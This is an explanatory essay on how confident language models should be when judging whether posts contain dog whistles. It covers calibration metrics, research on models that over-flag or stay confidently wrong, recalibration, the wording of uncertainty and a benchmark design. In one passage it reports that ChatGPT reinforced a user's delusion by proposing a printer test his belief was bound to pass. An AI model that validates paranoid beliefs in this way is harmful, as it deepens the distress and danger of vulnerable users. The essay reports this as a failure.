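Annotator error is a serious problem for any dataset of dog whistles that relies on ordinary readers. In Kruk and colleagues' test, crowdworkers were wrong about a third of the time on whether a dog whistle was present. The sentences had known answers, so these were mistakes rather than differences in point of view. Local knowledge can matter as much as knowledge of famous codes. Xu and Jurgens cite a study in which community insiders labelled gang-related language differently from academics.

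*Subjective Logic Encodings* (Vasilakes, Zerva and Ananiadou, 2025) proposes treating each label as an opinion that carries less weight if the annotator is unreliable. If an annotator has a reliability of 10%, a vote for "innocent" counts as 10% innocent and 90% "don't know", with nothing added to "coded". An uninformed crowd therefore produces an uncertain answer instead of a confident wrong one. The method recovered the true labels better than majority voting or simple averaging did, but only in artificial data where the researchers had set each annotator's reliability. They knew of no real dataset that recorded all the information the method needs.

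Asking annotators for reasons is another way to separate mistakes from real differences. For one dataset in the 2025 competition, four annotators labelled 500 pairs of sentences and explained each label. In a second round, they judged whether each label and its explanation were valid. Researchers could adapt this for dog whistles by asking annotators whether they know an expression, showing them a sourced explanation and some of the author's other posts, and then asking them to label it again. If their labels converge, the disagreement was about knowledge or context; if not, it is more likely to be about definitions or values.

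A platform can settle disagreements over definitions for its own purposes by choosing a rule. *Hate Speech Criteria* (2022) argues that most hate speech datasets exist to train yes-or-no classifiers, which need consistent labels. Preserving every annotator's own definition would make the rule harder to learn. A soft label should preserve only the disagreement that remains among people who know the code, have seen the context and are answering the same question.

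It is hard to tell who knows a code. The people who use it know it best, but they have reason to deny knowing it. Researchers who study extremism know many codes but may be too quick to see them. A test of annotators' knowledge should include innocent posts that closely resemble coded ones, so that annotators can't pass by calling everything coded.

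## Measuring a model's confidence

To test a model's confidence against labels, researchers need a confidence score, which is an estimate of the probability that the model's answer is right. An answer such as "yes, this is a dog whistle" does not include one. If a model answers "not coded" with 90% confidence, it gives the post a 10% probability of being coded.

### Where the number comes from

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number with its answer. For example, a model asked whether the 88 in a username is coded might answer "yes, 80%". This method works with any chatbot. But the model produces the 80% by predicting plausible text, as it does all its output, so the number may reflect how people usually express confidence more than how often the model is right on such questions.

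Another method is to ask the question several times. A model's choice of words is partly random, so its answers can differ. If eight out of ten are "yes", the score is 80%. Researchers sometimes vary the wording of the question too. Ten runs cost about ten times as much as one, and with ten yes-or-no answers the majority's share can take only six values, from 50% to 100%.

The third method uses the model's own probabilities. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and before each one it assigns a probability to every possible token. Researchers take the probabilities of "yes" and "no" and rescale them to add up to 1. If "yes" has 54%, "no" has 6% and other tokens share the rest, the score for "yes" is 0.54 / (0.54 + 0.06) = 90%. Chatbot users never see these probabilities, and many interfaces for developers do not supply them. In a variant called P(True), researchers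 show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true and use the probability of "True".

*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) distinguishes the method of estimating confidence from the calibration of the resulting scores. A model's scores can be well calibrated with one method and badly calibrated with another, even on the same answers.

### Three measures of a confidence score

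Two hypothetical models each answer ten questions and get seven right. Model A gives 90% confidence to five answers, all of which are right, and 60% to the other five, two of which are right. Model B gives 70% to all ten.

Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the answers into bins with similar confidence, often ten bins of equal width. It then averages the gap between confidence and accuracy, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

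ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in bin × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Model A's ECE is 0.5 × |1.0 − 0.9| + 0.5 × |0.4 − 0.6| = 0.15. Model B's is 0, a perfect score, because its confidence equals its accuracy. But B's confidence doesn't help a user find the three mistakes. With model A, the user could find all three by checking the five less confident answers.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures this ability to separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half:

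AUROC = (pairs where the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) / all pairs

Seven right answers and three wrong ones make 21 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. For model A, the right answer scores higher in 15 pairs and ties in 6. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is 18/21, or 0.86. For model B, every pair is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5, no better than chance. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so model A's would be the same if it had stated 9% and 6% instead of 90% and 60%.

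The Brier score is sensitive to both problems. It is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where a right answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Model A scores 0.145 and model B scores 0.21. For comparison, assigning 50% to every answer scores 0.25.

### Confidence that ignores difficulty

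*Don't Go To Extremes* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2024) is the founding study of models' confidence in detecting implicit hate speech. It tested Llama 2, Mixtral and GPT-3.5 on 1,200 texts each from Latent Hatred and SBIC, a collection of social media posts, and 260 from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups. Half of each sample was hateful, and the researchers had removed texts with profanity. They used five types of prompt. The first asked for a yes or no, the second offered a choice between A and B, and the third had a blank to fill with "hateful" or "neutral". The fourth asked for a yes or no with an explanation, and the fifth asked for a yes or no with the target of the statement.

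Llama 2 and Mixtral flagged far too many harmless texts from Latent Hatred and SBIC. With the A-or-B prompt, Mixtral found 99.5% of the hateful texts in Latent Hatred, but its precision was only 51.6%, which means it also flagged about 93% of the harmless ones. On SBIC it flagged everything. GPT-3.5 was much more balanced, with a recall of 75.8% and a precision of 70.1% on Latent Hatred with the same prompt.

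Zhang and colleagues attribute the false alarms to harmless texts that mention both sensitive groups and sensitive topics. Their example is the news line "vandals target black women Maryland home", which reports an attack on the women and expresses no hostility to them. The harmless texts in ToxiGen lacked this combination, and the models mostly did not over-flag them. The explanation is plausible, but the researchers did not test it by changing only the group named in a text. The format of the question also mattered, so sensitive names cannot be the only cause of the errors. When Mixtral got the A-or-B prompt with ToxiGen, it flagged none of the harmless texts and missed 84% of the hateful ones.

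The models' confidence hardly responded to how difficult the texts were. These are GPT-3.5's results on Latent Hatred, where it was right a little over 70% of the time, and on ToxiGen, where it was nearly always right:

| | ECE, Latent Hatred | ECE, ToxiGen | AUROC, Latent Hatred | AUROC, ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 0.054 | 0.144 | 0.580 | 0.788 |
| Agreement | 0.170 | 0.035 | 0.575 | 0.704 |
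| Token probability | 0.151 | 0.045 | 0.667 | 0.959 |

The model's stated confidence had the lowest calibration error of the three methods on the hard texts and the highest on the easy ones. It clustered between 70% and 80% on both, which matched GPT-3.5's accuracy on Latent Hatred. Scores from the other two methods were mostly above 90%, which fit the easy texts better. A low calibration error was therefore largely due to a chance match between a method's usual scores and the model's accuracy.

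The prompt may have caused some of the clustering. It included six worked examples with stated confidences of 60%, 70%, 90%, 70%, 60% and 90% (an average of 73%), and the models may have imitated these values.

Mixtral's stated confidence on Latent Hatred is a real example of model B. Its ECE was a respectable 0.080, but its AUROC was 0.500, so its confidence was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Its Brier score was 0.260, slightly worse than the 0.250 it would have received by stating 50% for every answer.

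Token probabilities had the highest AUROC for all three models on all three datasets. GPT-3.5's 0.959 on ToxiGen in the table is less impressive than it looks, because the model made only about four to ten errors on that dataset, depending on the prompt.

### What has changed in newer models

Some current models can state a useful confidence when the hate is fairly plain. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026) tested four models on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences. Each model's accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences, was above 95%. The AUROC of the stated confidence was 0.925 for GLM-5.3-Flash and 0.904 for DeepSeek Flash, far better than Mixtral's 0.500. MiniMax M3.1 Flash scored only 0.778, and it stated at least 90% confidence in 84% of its wrong answers. Many of the sentences are as blunt as "Women are just so sickening", so these results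 may not carry over to dog whistles.

Results are worse on less clear-cut tasks. *Knowing When to Escalate* (Wawer and Chudziak, 2026) tests ways to predict which of 1,000 online comments human annotators would disagree about most. GPT-5.4-Nano's stated confidence predicted this with an AUROC of 0.61, and its agreement across ten runs did so with 0.64. Giving the model five moderators' points of view, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression, and comparing both the decisions and the reasons raised the AUROC to 0.72. These figures measure how well a score identifies disputed comments, not wrong answers, but they suggest that a model can express high confidence about a comment that divides people.

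In *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement*, Wang, Deng and Yang (2026) asked models to rate texts from 0 to 100 and to state the probability that each rating was close to the human one. For hate speech, GPT-5-nano's ECE was 0.659, an average gap of 66 percentage points between its confidence and its accuracy. The human ratings came from a statistical score that the researchers had rescaled to 0–100, and the model could not have determined where an ordinary insult belonged on that scale. Even so, its confidence should have reflected this uncertainty and been much lower.

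Newer models adjust their confidence to difficulty, though not enough. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) found that 11 models averaged 88% stated confidence and 79% accuracy across several tests of knowledge and reasoning. They were overconfident on the hard tests and underconfident on the easy ones. In one test, the models guessed how long a person of a given age and sex would live, then estimated how likely the guess was to be within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the actual lifespan. For the one-year range, their confidence averaged 34.2%, but the true probability was 9.6%.

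Models trained to reason before answering did much better on the lifespan test, with an average ECE of 0.037 compared with 0.150 for the others. But the difficulty of each question in that test is easy to judge, since a one-year range is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year range. When a post contains an unfamiliar code, a model that detects only the ordinary meaning has no such cue that the post is hard to interpret.

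Zhang and colleagues' finding about token probabilities has some recent support. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that stated confidence was uninformative in seven leading models, and that uncertainty calculated from token probabilities in a single run separated right answers from wrong ones substantially better. Wang and Song's results were less negative about stated confidence, and the choice of task probably explains much of the difference. Token probabilities can also be badly calibrated. In *ExPO-HM* (2025), a small open model judging hateful memes had an ECE of 0.525 and a Brier score of 0.590. Training that rewarded confident right answers and penalised confident wrong ones reduced the Brier score to 0.283.

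Over-sensitivity to group names looks less serious in the newer models. GLM-5.3-Flash wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group, but most of these false positives were reclaimed slurs, which the test includes for only some groups. When Wang and Song filled each of 421 sentence templates with seven groups, so that only the name changed, the excess for Black people shrank to 3.6 points. However, HateCheck's harmless templates are simpler than a news report about vandals, so the older problem may persist in texts that combine a group with a violent topic.

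Changing the name had a larger effect on hateful sentences. Hy4 Preview missed hateful statements about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same statements about other groups. It treated "I really can't stand women like you" as personal dislike, but flagged the version about trans people as hate speech. The models' confidence in their errors did not differ systematically between groups, so sending low-confidence answers to a human reviewer would not correct the imbalance.

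### Why repeated runs agree on a mistake

Repeated runs of a model do not provide independent evidence about a post. They use the same trained model and usually the same prompt, and randomness only affects the choice among answers to which the model already assigns meaningful probability. If a model has a 95% chance of answering "innocent" each time, about 19 of 20 runs will give that answer whether or not the post is coded. More runs give a more precise estimate of the 95% but no more information about the post.

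Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, measured how often models consistently give the same wrong answer to difficult science questions. In the study, 53 people ran models 50 times on the four-option questions assigned to them. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer in at least 80% of the runs for 77% of its results, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate, so greater consistency did not indicate a better model. Still, all the models tested were more often right when their answers were more consistent. Part of the consistency came from a tendency to choose options in certain positions, which could also affect a question that offers "A: coded" and "B: innocent".

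Larger models may not solve the problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for errors in which 15 repeated answers all had the same meaning as the original wrong one. As models grew, errors that varied between runs became much rarer, but these consistent errors did not. A method based on how much the answers varied had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for the varying errors and only 0.36 to 0.54 for the consistent ones. That failure follows almost by definition, since the consistent answers all had the same meaning. More worryingly, token probabilities and P(True) also did worse on the consistent errors.

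Reasoning can make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, compared two open models with their reasoning mode on and off, leaving the models otherwise unchanged. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. On one science test, the chance of a match rose from 65% to 77% for the smaller model. Reasoning also made the models wrong less often.

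In the smaller model, answers with a higher token probability were more likely to be right when reasoning was off, but more likely to be wrong when it was on. This may be because a model that reasons has already reached a conclusion before it writes its final answer, so the probability partly measures whether the answer follows from that reasoning.

Agreement between runs is an especially poor measure of confidence on a yes-or-no question, because any two runs that are wrong about whether a post is coded must give the same answer. Runs can disagree in more ways when the model is asked to name the coded expression and its meaning. If ten runs all answer "yes" but find four different codes, the unanimous "yes" deserves little trust.

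Asking a different model can also help. Tan and colleagues found that a larger model from another company shared only 9.6% of one model's consistent errors. But the four models in Wang and Song's test were all wrong about the same 26 sentences, when chance would have produced about three. Most were insults such as "You are human garbage", which the models called hate speech. HateCheck does not count these as hate speech because they target no protected group. The models shared a broader definition of hate than HateCheck's, so asking more of them would have made the answer look more certain without settling which definition to use.

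### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration adjusts a model's confidence scores to more closely match how often its answers are right. If answers given with 90% confidence are right only 70% of the time, for example, a score of 90% is changed to 70%. Researchers fit the rule for converting scores by comparing them with outcomes on labelled examples that they have not used for training or testing.

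Temperature scaling, one of the simplest rules, divides the logarithm of the odds by a constant. A constant of 2 turns a score of 95% (odds of 19 to 1) into 81% (odds of about 4.4 to 1). A constant above 1 moves every score towards 50% but never past it, so the rule can't fully correct scores if answers with 90% confidence are right only a quarter of the time. Platt scaling can handle such a case because it can also shift all the scores up or down.

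Like the correction for prevalence, these rules normally keep the scores in the same order, so they leave the AUROC unchanged. If a model gives 90% confidence to every answer, right or wrong, the best correction is to replace each 90% with the model's overall accuracy, which makes the model equivalent to model B.

Wang, Deng and Yang saw something close to this when they recalibrated their models' ratings. Platt scaling reduced GPT-5-mini's average ECE from 0.533 to 0.031, but it tended to squeeze the scores into a narrow range around the average accuracy. They call this "resolution collapse" and prefer temperature scaling because it preserves the order of the scores. But in their own results, GPT-5-mini's Brier score after temperature scaling was 0.249, about what it would get by giving 50% to every answer and worse than the 0.157 after Platt scaling. Calibrated scores that vary little are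 not very informative, but they are still better than a wide range of inaccurate ones.

They also fitted a separate rule for each dataset, using 1,000 labelled examples, and a rule that works on one dataset may fail on another. In *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested models that screen chatbot conversations for unsafe content and found that calibration varied widely between datasets. WildGuard's ECE ranged from 0.044 to 0.338 across seven sets of user requests, so no single correction could suit all of them.

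When labelled examples are unavailable, developers can try contextual calibration. They give the model an input with no content, such as "N/A", to measure its bias towards each answer, then adjust its scores on real inputs to cancel that bias. Liu and colleagues found this effective for classifying users' requests, while temperature scaling worked better for chatbots' replies. Contextual calibration can correct a general tendency to answer "unsafe", but not one that appears only when a post mentions immigration, because an input with no content doesn't trigger it.

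A change in prevalence can make a confidence score misleading without affecting its ECE. Suppose the invented detector from earlier, with a recall of 87% and a false positive rate of 15%, gives every answer a confidence of 85%. Its overall accuracy is about 85% whether half the posts are coded or only 1%, so its ECE stays close to zero. But when only 1% are coded, just 5.5% of its "coded" answers are right, compared with 99.8% of its "innocent" ones. Researchers therefore need to check the two kinds of answer separately. Saerens and colleagues' adjustment for prevalence can correct the scores if its conditions hold.

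A new code is a harder problem. Suppose a model gives 1,000 posts a 5% probability of being coded, and 50 of them are, so it is well calibrated. Then a new code spreads that the model can't recognize, and 150 of the next 1,000 posts with that score turn out to be coded. Recalibrating on fresh labels would raise all 1,000 scores to 15%, which would be correct on average, but the posts with the new code would still score the same as the uncoded ones. To separate them, the model would have to learn to recognize the code.

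## How an answer should state its uncertainty

Even a calibrated probability can mislead a user who applies it to the wrong claim. For example, a model might assign a 95% probability to the claim that "cosmopolitan" is an antisemitic dog whistle in a particular post. That figure may cover only whether the code exists, but the user may think it is 95% likely that the author is an antisemite.

### One number for three claims

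A full accusation combines three claims: that the code exists, that this post uses it and that the author intended it. Suppose the code has a 95% chance of existing. If it exists, there is a 40% chance that the post uses it, and if the post uses it, there is a 70% chance that the author meant it. Then:

chance of a coded use = 0.95 × 0.4 = 38%

chance of an intended coded use = 0.95 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 27%

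A model could assign 95%, 38% or 27% to the sentence "this is a dog whistle" and be well calibrated each time, depending on which claim the sentence expresses. Its answer therefore needs to specify the claim that the probability refers to.

Multiplying the probabilities works only if each one is the chance that a claim is true given that the previous claim is true. The 70%, for example, is the chance that the author meant the code if the post uses it. A model that multiplied the overall chances instead (95%, 38% and 27%) would count the same doubts several times and get about 10%.

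Separating the claims also shows which evidence would help most. Proving that the code exists would raise the final figure only from 27% to 28%. Evidence, perhaps from the author's other posts, that raised the chance of coded use from 40% to 90% would raise the final figure to 60%. With an 88 in a username, nearly all the doubt is about use, since the code certainly exists and someone who uses it almost certainly means it. With "inner city", there may be more doubt about intention.

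### Two replies about one username

Suppose an account called "mike88" starts following someone, who asks a model whether its owner is a neo-Nazi. The user supplies only the name. This is a poor reply:

> Yes, this is a major red flag. 88 is a well-known neo-Nazi code for "Heil Hitler", because H is the eighth letter of the alphabet. White supremacists put it in usernames to signal their beliefs while keeping plausible deniability. I'm 95% confident that this is a hate symbol.

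What it says about the code is true, but none of it is evidence about this account. This is a better reply:

> Probably not. Neo-Nazis do use 88 to mean "Heil Hitler", but many people put it in a username because they were born in 1988 or just like the number. I've only seen the name, and neo-Nazi accounts are rare. If this is an ordinary social network, I'd guess about a 2% chance that the owner means the Nazi code, and very probably less than 10%. The chance would be much higher on a far-right forum or if the profile had other neo-Nazi symbols, and lower if the owner was born in 1988. You'll learn more from the account's posts.

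The 2% comes from the invented rates in the earlier username example. A real model would have to guess those rates, so the reply presents its figure as a guess and gives an upper limit. It also states the assumed type of site, because the right answer for the same name would be different on another type of site.

### How people read stated uncertainty

The better reply gives a number because people interpret words very differently. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people take "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. A model that said "it's possible that he's a neo-Nazi" when it meant 2% would mislead almost everyone. People also read the same word as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. A neo-Nazi follower is rare but alarming, so the rarity would lower a reader's estimate while the alarm would raise it,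 and a model can't easily predict which effect will be stronger.

An answer is safer if it uses words that people interpret consistently. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) lists five expressions that are consistent enough for standard scales in medicine and intelligence work: "very likely", "likely", "possible", "unlikely" and "very unlikely". That standard can't be very strict, since the list includes "possible". "Likely" is more useful than "possible". *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (2026) cites one study in which people put "likely" at 72% on average, and another in which the middle half of the answers ran from 55% to 85%.

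Numbers are less ambiguous than words, although people often find words more natural. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025) found that models could learn to express their confidence almost as well in words as in numbers. A reply can use both, as in "unlikely, about 2%".

People can still misunderstand what a percentage measures. For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight people who use AI. Some thought 85% confidence meant an 85% chance that the answer was right. Others thought it meant that 85% of the answer was accurate, or that 85% of it came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the chatbot had already checked its answer, so she wouldn't need to. "There's about a 2% chance that the owner means the Nazi code" is therefore better than "confidence: 2%".

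A separate label may have little effect anyway. Warren and colleagues showed 5,151 American AI users a screenshot of a chatbot's answer about gardening, maths or medicine. Those who also saw a confidence signal rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 out of 5 and low-confidence answers at 3.62. The difference is tiny, given that the confidence percentages in the experiment were 85% and 30%.

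Uncertainty had a much stronger effect in Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, where it was part of the answer. In that study, 301 people estimated the chance that answers from three older models were right. They were much less confident in answers that began "I am not sure" than in those that began "I am sure". Each person judged 40 answers and could notice how the wording varied, whereas Warren and colleagues' participants saw only one answer, which may explain much of the difference between the studies.

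With the models' ordinary explanations, people were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC of their estimates was about 0.6, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' token probabilities. The token probabilities therefore contained useful information about reliability that the explanations did not convey. When Steyvers and colleagues looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, people's estimates were better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

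Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at spotting mistakes. This is especially dangerous with codes, because a model can always add more of a code's history. Three paragraphs about neo-Nazi numerology would make the poor reply more convincing without adding any evidence about mike88.

Matching the wording to the model's confidence did not help people choose the right answer themselves, probably because most of them lacked specialist knowledge. Someone who learns that a model is unsure about a code may not be able to decipher it either, so the reply should also suggest where to look next.

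But a breakdown of the uncertainty can discourage people from looking things up. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people AI answers to eight hard medical questions, half of them wrong. One group saw a diagram with an uncertainty score for each step of the argument. They were less confident in their own answers than people who saw no scores, but searched the web on only 25% of questions, while people who saw no scores did so on 34%. Highlighting uncertain words, rather than showing the diagram, made people agree with the AI more often. Neither display nor a single overall score made people significantly more accurate.

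Separate probabilities for existence, use and intention could also make an answer look so thorough that users see no need to check it. The evidence for this is indirect, since the experiment used an interactive diagram and medical questions. Still, most users probably don't need all three figures. The reply about mike88 gives one probability, for the claim the user cares about, and explains the rest in words.

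### When to act on a probability

A probability doesn't by itself say what to do. Suppose that falsely accusing an innocent person has a cost F, that missing a real code has a cost M, and that correct decisions cost nothing. If the probability of a code is p, the expected cost of accusing is (1 − p)F and the expected cost of doing nothing is pM. Accusing is better when:

p > F / (F + M)

If a false accusation is nine times as bad as a missed code, the threshold is 9 / (9 + 1), or 90%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two harms, but someone has to choose that ratio. People targeted by coded hate may consider a miss far more serious than a platform does, and no measurement can settle that disagreement.

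The threshold also depends on the action. These ratios are only illustrations:

| Action | Claim that matters | False alarm : miss | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send the post to a human moderator | Use | 1 : 19 | 5% |
| Remove the post | Use | 3 : 1 | 75% |
| Accuse a named person | Intention | 19 : 1 | 95% |

The "cosmopolitan" post has a 38% chance of coded use and a 27% chance of intended use, so it should go to a moderator. Nobody should remove it or accuse its author on that evidence alone. The threshold for accusing a named person is high because a mistake can do lasting harm, as it did to the San Diego worker who lost his job over a photograph of his hand.

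When a reader asks a question, the model doesn't need a threshold, because it can give its estimate and let the reader decide. A reader who only wants to block mike88 can reasonably do so at 2%, since a mistaken block does almost no harm, but one who wants to write to his employer needs far stronger evidence.

Researchers who count coded posts don't need a probability threshold. If 1,000 posts each have a 5% chance of being coded, the best estimate is 50 coded posts, but counting only the posts above 50% would give zero. Researchers who want a clean collection of examples, as Kruk and colleagues did, should set a high threshold.

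The rule works only if the probabilities are calibrated. Suppose a platform makes 100 accusations, each with a stated probability of 90%, but only 70 are correct. If each false accusation does 9 units of harm and each correct one prevents 1, the accusations do 270 units of harm and prevent only 70.

A model should report its actual confidence, without lowering it out of caution. Warren and colleagues suggest that cautious indicators may be preferable, partly because people consider it worse to follow bad advice than to ignore good advice. In their experiment, half of the answers were wrong, and when participants found out whether theirs was right, average trust fell by 0.57 points after high-confidence answers and by 0.41 after low-confidence ones. But a moderator's threshold for removing a post already accounts for which mistake is worse. If a model lowers a true 92% to 80%, a moderator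 with a threshold of 90% will leave up a post that should come down.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI and Anthropic both publish guidelines that ask their models to be honest about uncertainty. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists the rules in the February 2025 version of OpenAI's guidelines, the Model Spec. "Don't be sycophantic" was a "user-level" rule, whereas "Express uncertainty" was only a "guideline". A user has to override a user-level rule explicitly, but context alone can override a guideline (Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*). A user who demands a one-word answer might therefore get one with no sign of doubt. Even then, if the user asks whether "mike88" has a coded meaning, "unlikely" is a better answer than "no".

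Later versions add guidance that applies to suspected codes. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) lists expressing uncertainty as one way to limit the harm from a model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) state that an August update clarified how to handle "false or unsupported premises", which would include the assumption that a phrase has a hidden meaning.

In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is honesty and transparency, which includes being truthful about what the model is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is human agency. Under a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, the model should not substitute its own judgement for the user's, but it can raise consequences the user may have overlooked, for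 example that they might later regret sending an angry email. If someone asks for help with a public post calling mike88 a Nazi, the model could likewise point out how weak the evidence is.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says the company wants its model to be "exceptionally helpful while also being honest". Mowshowitz's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* lists being calibrated as part of honesty. A web summary, also called *Claude's Constitution*, adds that the model should be free of "epistemic cowardice", which means giving vague answers to avoid controversy. The model should therefore not give a noncommittal reply about an obvious neo-Nazi account, and calibration also requires it not to give a confident one about mike88.

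Under guidelines like these, a model should change its estimate when a user gives evidence, but not because the user sounds certain. If the model puts the probability that someone is a Nazi at 2%, a user saying "I just know he's a Nazi" should leave it there, while "He posted a swastika last week" should raise it greatly, if true.

These documents describe what developers want, and models don't always comply. *SpecEval* (2025) tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found consistent gaps between their behavior and their developers' own guidelines. Other models did the grading, so the size of the gaps is uncertain.

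### Whether hedging protects dog whistlers

A serious objection to this caution is that it can help dog whistlers, who only need to keep people unsure whether a remark was innocent. If a model always answers that a phrase "could have several meanings", it gives the speaker an excuse before anyone has accused him. The people he is attacking also hear from an apparently neutral source that they may be imagining things.

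The objection is right about constant hedging, which calibration also rules out. Suppose an account has an 88 in its name, posted egg dumplings on Hitler's birthday and has a neo-Nazi emblem as its profile picture. In the earlier example, the first two clues brought the probability that the 88 was coded to about 50%. If the emblem is an independent clue and 100 times as common on coded accounts as on others, the probability rises to 99%. The model should then say, "Yes, this account is almost certainly using 88 to mean 'Heil Hitler'." Adding that some people were born in 1988 would be true but misleading, because it would suggest more doubt than the evidence leaves. If the model hedges equally about this account and mike88, users also can't tell from its answers which one is more likely to be using a code.

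A model can often state one claim firmly while being unsure of another. It can state without hedging that "cosmopolitan" has a history as an antisemitic code and that some Jewish readers will recognise it, even if it can't tell what a particular author meant. Explaining the code makes it harder to use, just as critics made Willie Horton's name harder to use by explaining it.

This doesn't fully answer the objection, because a careful speaker can keep every post at or below a 40% chance of being coded. Looking at many posts together may help, but the arithmetic is easy to get wrong. If ten posts each had a 40% chance of being coded and were independent, the chance that at least one was coded would be 1 − 0.6¹⁰, or 99.4%. But someone who uses a phrase innocently will probably do so every time, so ten posts are hardly more suspicious than one. The model needs to look for differences between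 the posts, such as whether the phrase appears mainly when the author is writing about Jews. Some skilled dog whistlers will still escape, and a person who sets a 95% threshold for accusing people has chosen to accept that.

### People who believe a message is meant for them

Stein-Erik Soelberg's questions about his food receipt called for a different kind of reply. With the chance of a hidden message practically zero, a long analysis could only make the idea seem more reasonable. A better answer might have been:

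> I don't see a hidden message here. It looks like an ordinary receipt listing dishes and their prices. It sounds as though you're feeling watched, and that must be frightening. I don't want to search it for symbols, because I could find some in any receipt and they wouldn't mean anything. Is there someone you trust who could be with you today? A doctor could help with this feeling too. If you think you or anyone else might be in danger, please call emergency services now.

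The reply gives no percentage. Even "a 1% chance" would be far too high, and a frightened person might take it as confirmation that the threat is real. "I can't rule it out" has the same problem, especially because people take uncertain words to mean a higher probability when the consequences are severe.

The reply also recognises the person's fear without agreeing with the belief behind it. This can be difficult for models. Nature Asia's *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025) describes research finding that models may not reliably acknowledge a user's incorrect beliefs. A model that only recites facts about receipts could leave the person feeling unheard. How best to word such a reply is a clinical question that a calibrated probability can't answer.

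A model should not propose a test that the belief is bound to pass, as ChatGPT did with Soelberg's printer. It also should not certify that someone is sane, because it can't examine them. If it claimed earlier in the conversation to have found symbols, it should say plainly that it was wrong. Otherwise the user can keep citing the earlier answer as evidence.

Some people do receive coded threats. If a woman's violent former partner sends her a card with the date of an assault on it, she has good reason to think the date is a message, because the sender knows her, has a reason to threaten her and can reach her. None of this is true of a shop receipt that happens to show the same date. A model that isn't sure whether an item is a threat can ask who sent it and whether that person has threatened the user before. If the answers point to a real threat, the model should say so clearly and help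 the user keep the evidence and contact the police or a domestic violence service.

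## Designing an evaluation

No published benchmark seems to measure whether models are calibrated when they judge coded language. Firoozfar et al. and Wan et al. both published test sets in 2026, but neither team scored the models' confidence. The nearest calibration results are for implicit hate speech (Zhang et al., 2024) and hateful memes (*ExPO-HM*). Researchers building such a benchmark could borrow some of the items and most of the scoring methods, but they would have to create the rest.

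### Choosing the items

The test needs at least six kinds of text:

| Item | Example | Coded? | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coded use | A post mocks a senator as "soy" | Yes | Yes |
| Innocent use of the same term | A recipe for soy milk | No | Yes |
| Referential use | A teacher explains why "soy" can be an insult | No | Scattered examples |
| Same topic without the term | A post says openly that liberal men are weak | No | Few |
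| Invented code | A post mentions "wet gravel" | No | Only a method |
| Recent code | A code that nobody had documented when the model's training data ended | Yes | No |

Kruk and colleagues supply only small numbers of the first two kinds. Their sentences without a dog whistle term are general speech, not posts on the same subjects as the coded ones. A model could therefore reject many of them simply because they are not about politics.

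Tuzhykov (2026), in *SITO*, shows how to build controls that more closely resemble harmful messages. The study, which a software company commissioned, tested a commercial detector of fraud and bullying on 1,179 harmful messages and 1,153 harmless ones, all synthetic. Some of the harmless messages kept most of the wording of a harmful one but not the harm. The detector wrongly flagged 5.8% of these near-copies, 1.3% of the ordinary messages on the same topics, and none of the warnings, accounts of past incidents or unrelated messages. A single false positive rate would depend heavily on the mix of harmless messages, so a test of coded language should report the rate for each kind.

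Close imitations also need careful checking. In Tuzhykov's first attempt, an AI judge found that 38 of the 71 imitations written by Gemini were still harmful.

Some items should come in pairs with the same wording but different contexts, so that a model that ignores the context must get one of each pair wrong. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, give the example of "don't tell your mum about our chats", sent to a 13-year-old by an unknown adult or by an older sibling planning a surprise. Likewise, two profiles could share the username "mike88", one with a 1988 birthday and the other with a swastika.

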